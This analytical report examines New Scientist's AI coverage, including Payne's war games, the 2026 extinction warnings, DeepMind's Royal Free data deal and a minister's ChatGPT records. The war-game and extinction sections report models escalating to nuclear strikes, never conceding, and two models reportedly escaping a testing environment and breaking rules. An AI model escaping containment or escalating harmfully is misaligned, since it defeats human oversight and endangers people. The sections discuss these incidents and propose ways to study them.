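Kenneth Payne's war games, which New Scientist covered in February 2026, provide a different kind of evidence, because Payne observed what models did instead of asking people what they expected. The magazine correctly reported that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. In the one game without a tactical nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne's paper on the games, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

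The unintended escalation in 86 per cent of the games came from accidents Payne had built into the simulation. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a miscommunication or technical failure, and only the affected player knew. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive action, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

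The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that its training, in which people rate a model's answers, made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. He adds that outsiders can't prove this, and that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

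Simulations by other researchers have had less alarming results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes games in which models usually kept nuclear strikes limited and aimed them at military operations. All-out war was rare in Payne's games too, so the two sets of results are closer than they sound. Neither is direct evidence about extinction by a rogue AI, because the models were playing leaders in a crisis that people had written for them, and nobody proposes to let them launch real weapons.

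### The warnings of 2026

When the war-game story appeared, extinction was out of fashion as a subject. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that opinion had shifted since 2023–24 and that AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He partly blamed sensational voices that had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In March, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduced an interview with Soares by recalling how quickly people had moved on.

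The subject came back in July. After two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risks, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

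Other magazines' responses varied. Hall reported in Scientific American, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that security experts wanted tighter oversight of AI, not panic. Ball, writing in Prospect in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. New Scientist's reports on the war games in February, on mathematics after May and on philosophers at AI companies in the summer covered what models and companies were already doing. These reports were all signed, and the leader in that summer issue was about synthetic biology, so they are poor evidence of any shift in the magazine's own view of extinction.

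### Is superintelligence near?

Aron's preference for established problems makes most sense if superintelligence is remote. The combined forecast in Grace's survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Respondents also expected AI to need about 22 years before it could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. A model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture less than three years later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities.

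Newport, who had argued in 2025 that progress was running into diminishing returns, still called superintelligence a fairy tale in 2026. His best remaining argument is that outperforming experts at many tasks is not the same as outperforming them at nearly all tasks. Mathematics is a good subject to train on because proofs are unusually easy to check, and much human work offers no such check. Still, forecasts in recent years have mostly underestimated progress, and researchers' own were too slow even for mathematics. A system that did nearly all expert work better than the experts would settle the question, but failure to build one by some date would only disprove predictions that it would exist by then.

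### Would it pursue goals nobody intended?

The July escape is the strongest recent evidence that capable systems can do things their makers tried to prevent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines also suggests that a model that shows restraint in one setting may not show it in another. But breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from having a lasting aim that conflicts with human survival. Newport reads the incidents as side effects of reckless experiments, which better-run companies could avoid.

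Researchers were divided on this even before those incidents. In Grace's survey, 82 per cent thought it likely that some advanced systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The typical respondent gave less than even odds to only one of the eleven traits in that question, taking actions to gain power, which is the trait that the case for extinction most depends on.

No experiment can settle the whole question safely, as Krueger pointed out, but some could narrow it. Researchers could test whether a model keeps to its intended aims in unfamiliar situations, when it has a real opportunity to do otherwise and no sign that it is being tested. Repeated failures, especially if they increased with ability, would strengthen the second step of the book's argument. Reliable success, along with a way to read a model's aims from its inner workings, would weaken that step considerably.

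### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Ball's charge that the industry imposed the story is somewhat plausible, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Some people called Hubinger's post fear marketing because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios replied that influential figures in AI had said similar things for years. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as marketing. A warning may be true even if a company profits from it.

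The warnings could also draw attention away from other harms. The researchers in Grace's survey seem to have worried about both: 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of worsening inequality. But money and parliamentary time are more limited than concern, so the lull of early 2026 is better evidence. If talk of extinction had been holding back action on present harms, those harms should have received more attention when it subsided, but by Amodei's account enthusiasm for AI's opportunities took over.

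That is one insider's impression, and someone could check it by counting articles, research grants and bills on bias, fraud and job losses before and after the wave of warnings that began in July 2026. A fall would support Aron's worry about wasted effort, while steady or rising counts would support Krueger, who thought public discussion was the remedy for both kinds of risk.

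## Investigations of AI in medicine and government, and the magazine's influence

Present-day harms from AI are easier to investigate than the risk of extinction, because companies and public bodies hold documents about those harms. New Scientist's two best-known AI investigations relied on such documents, one on a hospital trust's agreement with Google and the other on a minister's conversations with ChatGPT.

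### Patient records at the Royal Free

In July 2015 doctors from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, approached DeepMind, a British AI company owned by Google. They wanted software to help with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to some 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. The trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google in September, and that autumn it began sending patients' records to servers that Google had hired. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016. It described a phone app called Streams but did not say how many records the company held or what they contained.

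Hal Hodson, then a New Scientist reporter, supplied that information on 29 April. According to a later summary in the trade publication Digital Health, DeepMind had received five years of data on 1.6 million patients, most of whom had never had acute kidney injury. The University of Cambridge said the records identified people by name or other details, and some showed that a patient was HIV-positive or had had an abortion or a drug overdose. Some early coverage, such as MedCity News (2016), gave 1.6 million as the number of patients the three hospitals see in a year, but the regulator later used it, as Digital Health did, for the number of people whose data the trust had shared.

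*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) gives the fullest account of the agreement. Hodson had moved to The Economist by then, but in the paper he is still partly defending his own story. But the paper quotes the agreement at length, and the wording supports his main point. Besides kidney alerts, the agreement allowed DeepMind to build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It did not restrict the use of AI on the data.

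Streams used no machine learning. It applied a formula published by the NHS to the results of a routine blood test and sent an alert to a doctor's phone if the patient's kidneys seemed to be failing. Hodson's story was about an AI company's access to data and what the agreement would have let the company do later. It exposed a harm to privacy, and no patient suffered from a faulty algorithm.

### DeepMind's defence

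Google first responded that the story contained nothing new. A spokesperson told MedCity News that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier. But the February announcement had left out the scale of the transfer, which was the main thing Hodson reported.

DeepMind's health team made a much better defence in May 2017, when it complained to the journal that had published Powles and Hodson's paper. The team alleged 37 factual errors or unsupported statements in its letter, which the journal's editor reprinted in Kun (2018), *Editorial DeepMind*. The team argued that nobody can tell in advance which patients will return with a kidney injury, and that a doctor treating such an injury needs the patient's full history. Even a broken bone can be relevant, since about a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop a kidney injury. Ordinary hospital systems store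 everyone's past records for the same reason, and outside companies supply many of those systems.

Powles and Hodson had already answered a version of this argument. They wrote that if a patient's possible future need for Streams were enough to justify holding their records, DeepMind could hold the records of every patient in the NHS. They also cited the trust's estimate that acute kidney injury affects more than one in six in-patients, which leaves a large majority who might never need the app.

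DeepMind's argument works well for an app doctors already use to treat people, but less well for late 2015 and 2016, when the trust was still testing Streams. The trust had relied on implied consent, the rule that lets those treating a patient share records without asking each time. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, concluded that the purpose of the transfer was to test the app, not to provide direct care. ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes her letter to the trust.

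### The finding against the trust

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, found on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). The ICO also found that patients would not reasonably have expected anyone to use their records in this way, and that the trust should have been far more open with them. *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that later acted for patients, lists breaches of four of the Act's eight principles.

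The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to put things right. The trust had to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials;
- explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in those trials;
- complete a privacy assessment;
- commission an outside audit.

The ICO did not fine the Royal Free, and the trust could keep using Streams. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* points out that a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and says it is doubtful that this one qualified.

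The ICO ruled against the trust and not DeepMind because it treated the trust as the "data controller" and DeepMind as a "data processor". Under the Act, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries the main legal responsibility, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind could be considered a joint controller because it used its own expertise to decide how to structure and analyse the records. The ICO didn't adopt that view and did not find DeepMind in breach of the law.

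DeepMind nevertheless accepted some blame. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, admitted that the company underestimated the rules on patient data and thought too little about its accountability to patients. "We got that wrong," they wrote. They also called it a mistake not to publicise the work in 2015, which is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier claim that there had been nothing to reveal.

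The case took two more years to close. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit, which the trust published in June 2018. In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott disputed one of the audit's main arguments, that a clinician's conscience should decide whether a breach of confidence had occurred, and insisted on the patient's point of view. The ICO reported in July 2019 that the trust had done everything required. By then Streams had moved from DeepMind into Google, and in August 2021 Google announced that it was closing its health division, according to a timeline by the privacy campaign group medConfidential.

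A patient, Andrew Prismall, also sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. A High Court judge threw the claim out before trial in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), the barristers who had represented Prismall, explained that the difficulty was suing for everyone at once, because whether a person can reasonably expect privacy depends on their circumstances, which varied too much across the group. The judgment did not affect the ICO's finding, because the lawsuit involved a different legal claim against different defendants.

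### A minister's ChatGPT records

The Kyle investigation was smaller and faster. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. On 14 January 2025 his department (DSIT) received a freedom of information request for his entire ChatGPT history, as a full export from the account. The requester argued that what Kyle did as a minister was government data even if he owned the account personally. DSIT withheld the records on 11 February, according to its *FOI2025-00038* (2025).

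On the same day, the department received a narrower request for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses that Kyle had made "in his capacity as the Secretary of State". DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records that the department released them on 11 March. The department answered both requests at the end of the 20 working days that the law allows. DSIT's pages don't identify who made the requests, but they match London Freelance's account, in which the department refused Chris Stokel-Walker's first request and granted one limited to official use.

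That limit is probably why the request succeeded. The Freedom of Information Act can cover official business in a private account, but not a minister's private affairs, and a full export might have included both. Earlier attempts to obtain ministers' search histories had failed on the grounds that a search produces no new information, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*. ChatGPT writes an answer and keeps it alongside the question, so a conversation with it looks more like an exchange of emails.

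The records were fairly mundane. The Independent reported that Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. New Scientist wrote in its headline that the records revealed how he used ChatGPT "for policy advice". The question about businesses fits that description, but the other two hardly do, and one can't tell from a log of questions whether any answer influenced a policy. London Freelance raised the better objection that Kyle had asked a company's product how to get more people to use products like it.

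The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was delighted by the possible precedent but wished the magazine had published the raw records with its story so that readers could judge whether the questions it picked were typical.

### Did it change the law?

In December 2025 New Scientist claimed in a headline that it had "changed the UK's freedom of information laws", which is not literally true. Only Parliament can amend the Act. The Kyle release was DSIT's decision to answer one request, not a ruling by a court, a tribunal or the ICO, and it doesn't bind other departments or DSIT itself in future cases.

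In May 2026, five months after the headline, the ICO published guidance titled *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, under which both the prompts and the output fall under the Act if a public authority's staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. Stokel-Walker's second request relied on essentially the same principle.

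The ICO issued this guidance in response to AI-written requests from the public, rather than to the magazine's reporting. Officials were struggling with long, muddled demands that sometimes misquoted the law. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) presents the guidance as a response to that problem and says that it "does not change the law". The law firm Burges Salmon reached the same conclusion in *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests*. The Kyle case may have influenced the paragraphs on prompts, though neither ICO page mentions it.

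If the guidance is right, the Act already covered Kyle's conversations when he had them, so a more accurate headline would have said that New Scientist had tested the law. The magazine showed that a request for such records could succeed, which is useful to other journalists and may make ministers more careful about what they type.

DSIT's later practice is harder to judge. In March 2025 somebody asked the department for a copy of Stokel-Walker's request and the reply. It answered on 10 April that the material was already on its website and therefore technically exempt (DSIT, *Response*, 2025), but it linked to the page about the request it had refused, which was for the full export. This exchange shows little about how the department would treat another minister's chats, because nobody had asked for any, and one refusal and one release are too few to establish a settled practice.

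### Effects on institutions

The Royal Free case is much better evidence that the magazine can influence events. By 12 May 2016, 13 days after Hodson's story, the ICO had contacted the trust, and the National Data Guardian (2016) wrote to its chief executive with further questions. Digital Health credited New Scientist with the revelation and said criticism of the scale of the transfer had led to the ICO's inquiry. In November 2016 the trust and DeepMind replaced their agreement with a much more detailed contract, and DeepMind began publishing its contracts with other hospitals.

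It is uncertain how much of this would have happened without the story. medConfidential complained to both regulators after it appeared, so the magazine was not the only source of pressure. DeepMind also says it had appointed nine independent reviewers before any media criticism. But outsiders could hardly have complained about the scale of a transfer they didn't know about, and there had been no public argument over it in the two months after DeepMind's announcement. Hodson's story probably brought the inquiry forward and may have been necessary for it, while the complaint and the regulators' judgement probably determined its outcome.

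On the day of its finding, the ICO also published advice to other NHS bodies, *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. A later ICO account, *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*, quotes a member of staff who thought the case had shown the need for more guidance on using health data to develop new products. The account does not mention New Scientist, so the magazine's part in these wider effects is indirect.

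### Effects on readers

The argument that New Scientist changes what the public thinks about AI rests mostly on its reach. The magazine sells about 176,000 copies an issue, and other outlets carry its stories to people who don't read it. STV News' *Google 'given access to 1.6 million NHS patient records'* brought the DeepMind story to Scottish viewers, and MedCity News brought it to American health executives. The Independent carried the story about Kyle's prompts to its own readers, and the war-game headline about nuclear strikes spread even more widely.

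A magazine's reach measures how many people could have seen a story. It doesn't show whether they read it, remembered it or changed their minds. Subscribers to a science magazine probably already know more about AI than most people, so a survey that found them better informed would prove very little about the magazine's influence. Many readers also see the same news elsewhere and use chatbots themselves, which may affect their opinions more than any article does.

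Research on AI coverage doesn't show how New Scientist influences its readers. The best-known British study, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford in 2018, analysed 760 articles from six UK outlets, not including New Scientist, and found that nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. The Royal Free and Kyle stories don't fit that pattern, since both used documents to check what a company or a minister had said, but two investigations are too few to show what the magazine's routine coverage is like. Koushik and Zenil's 2025 study of headlines did include New Scientist, but neither it nor Natale and Ballatore's study of the early magazine examined readers.

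An experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers would recruit adults who don't subscribe and give a random half six months of free access, with a weekly email linking to the magazine's AI articles. The other half would get the same access after the study ended. Everyone would answer the same questions at the start, at the end and some months later. Some questions would test factual knowledge, such as whether the ICO's 2017 finding was against DeepMind or the hospital trust. Others would cover opinions, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction or whether a hospital should share records with a technology company.

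Such effects are likely to be small, so the study would need many participants. Each group would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or roughly 1,570 people, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If only half of those with access read anything, the average difference would halve and each group would need four times as many people, or about 6,300.

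A second, cheaper experiment could test how the paywall affects what readers learn. One group would see only the headline and summary line of the war-game story, another would read the full article, and a third would read an unrelated story. All three would then estimate how often the models chose nuclear weapons and whether these were mostly tactical or strategic. If the headline group's estimates were less accurate than those of the group given the unrelated story, the magazine would be misinforming some of the people it reaches, even if the full article was sound.
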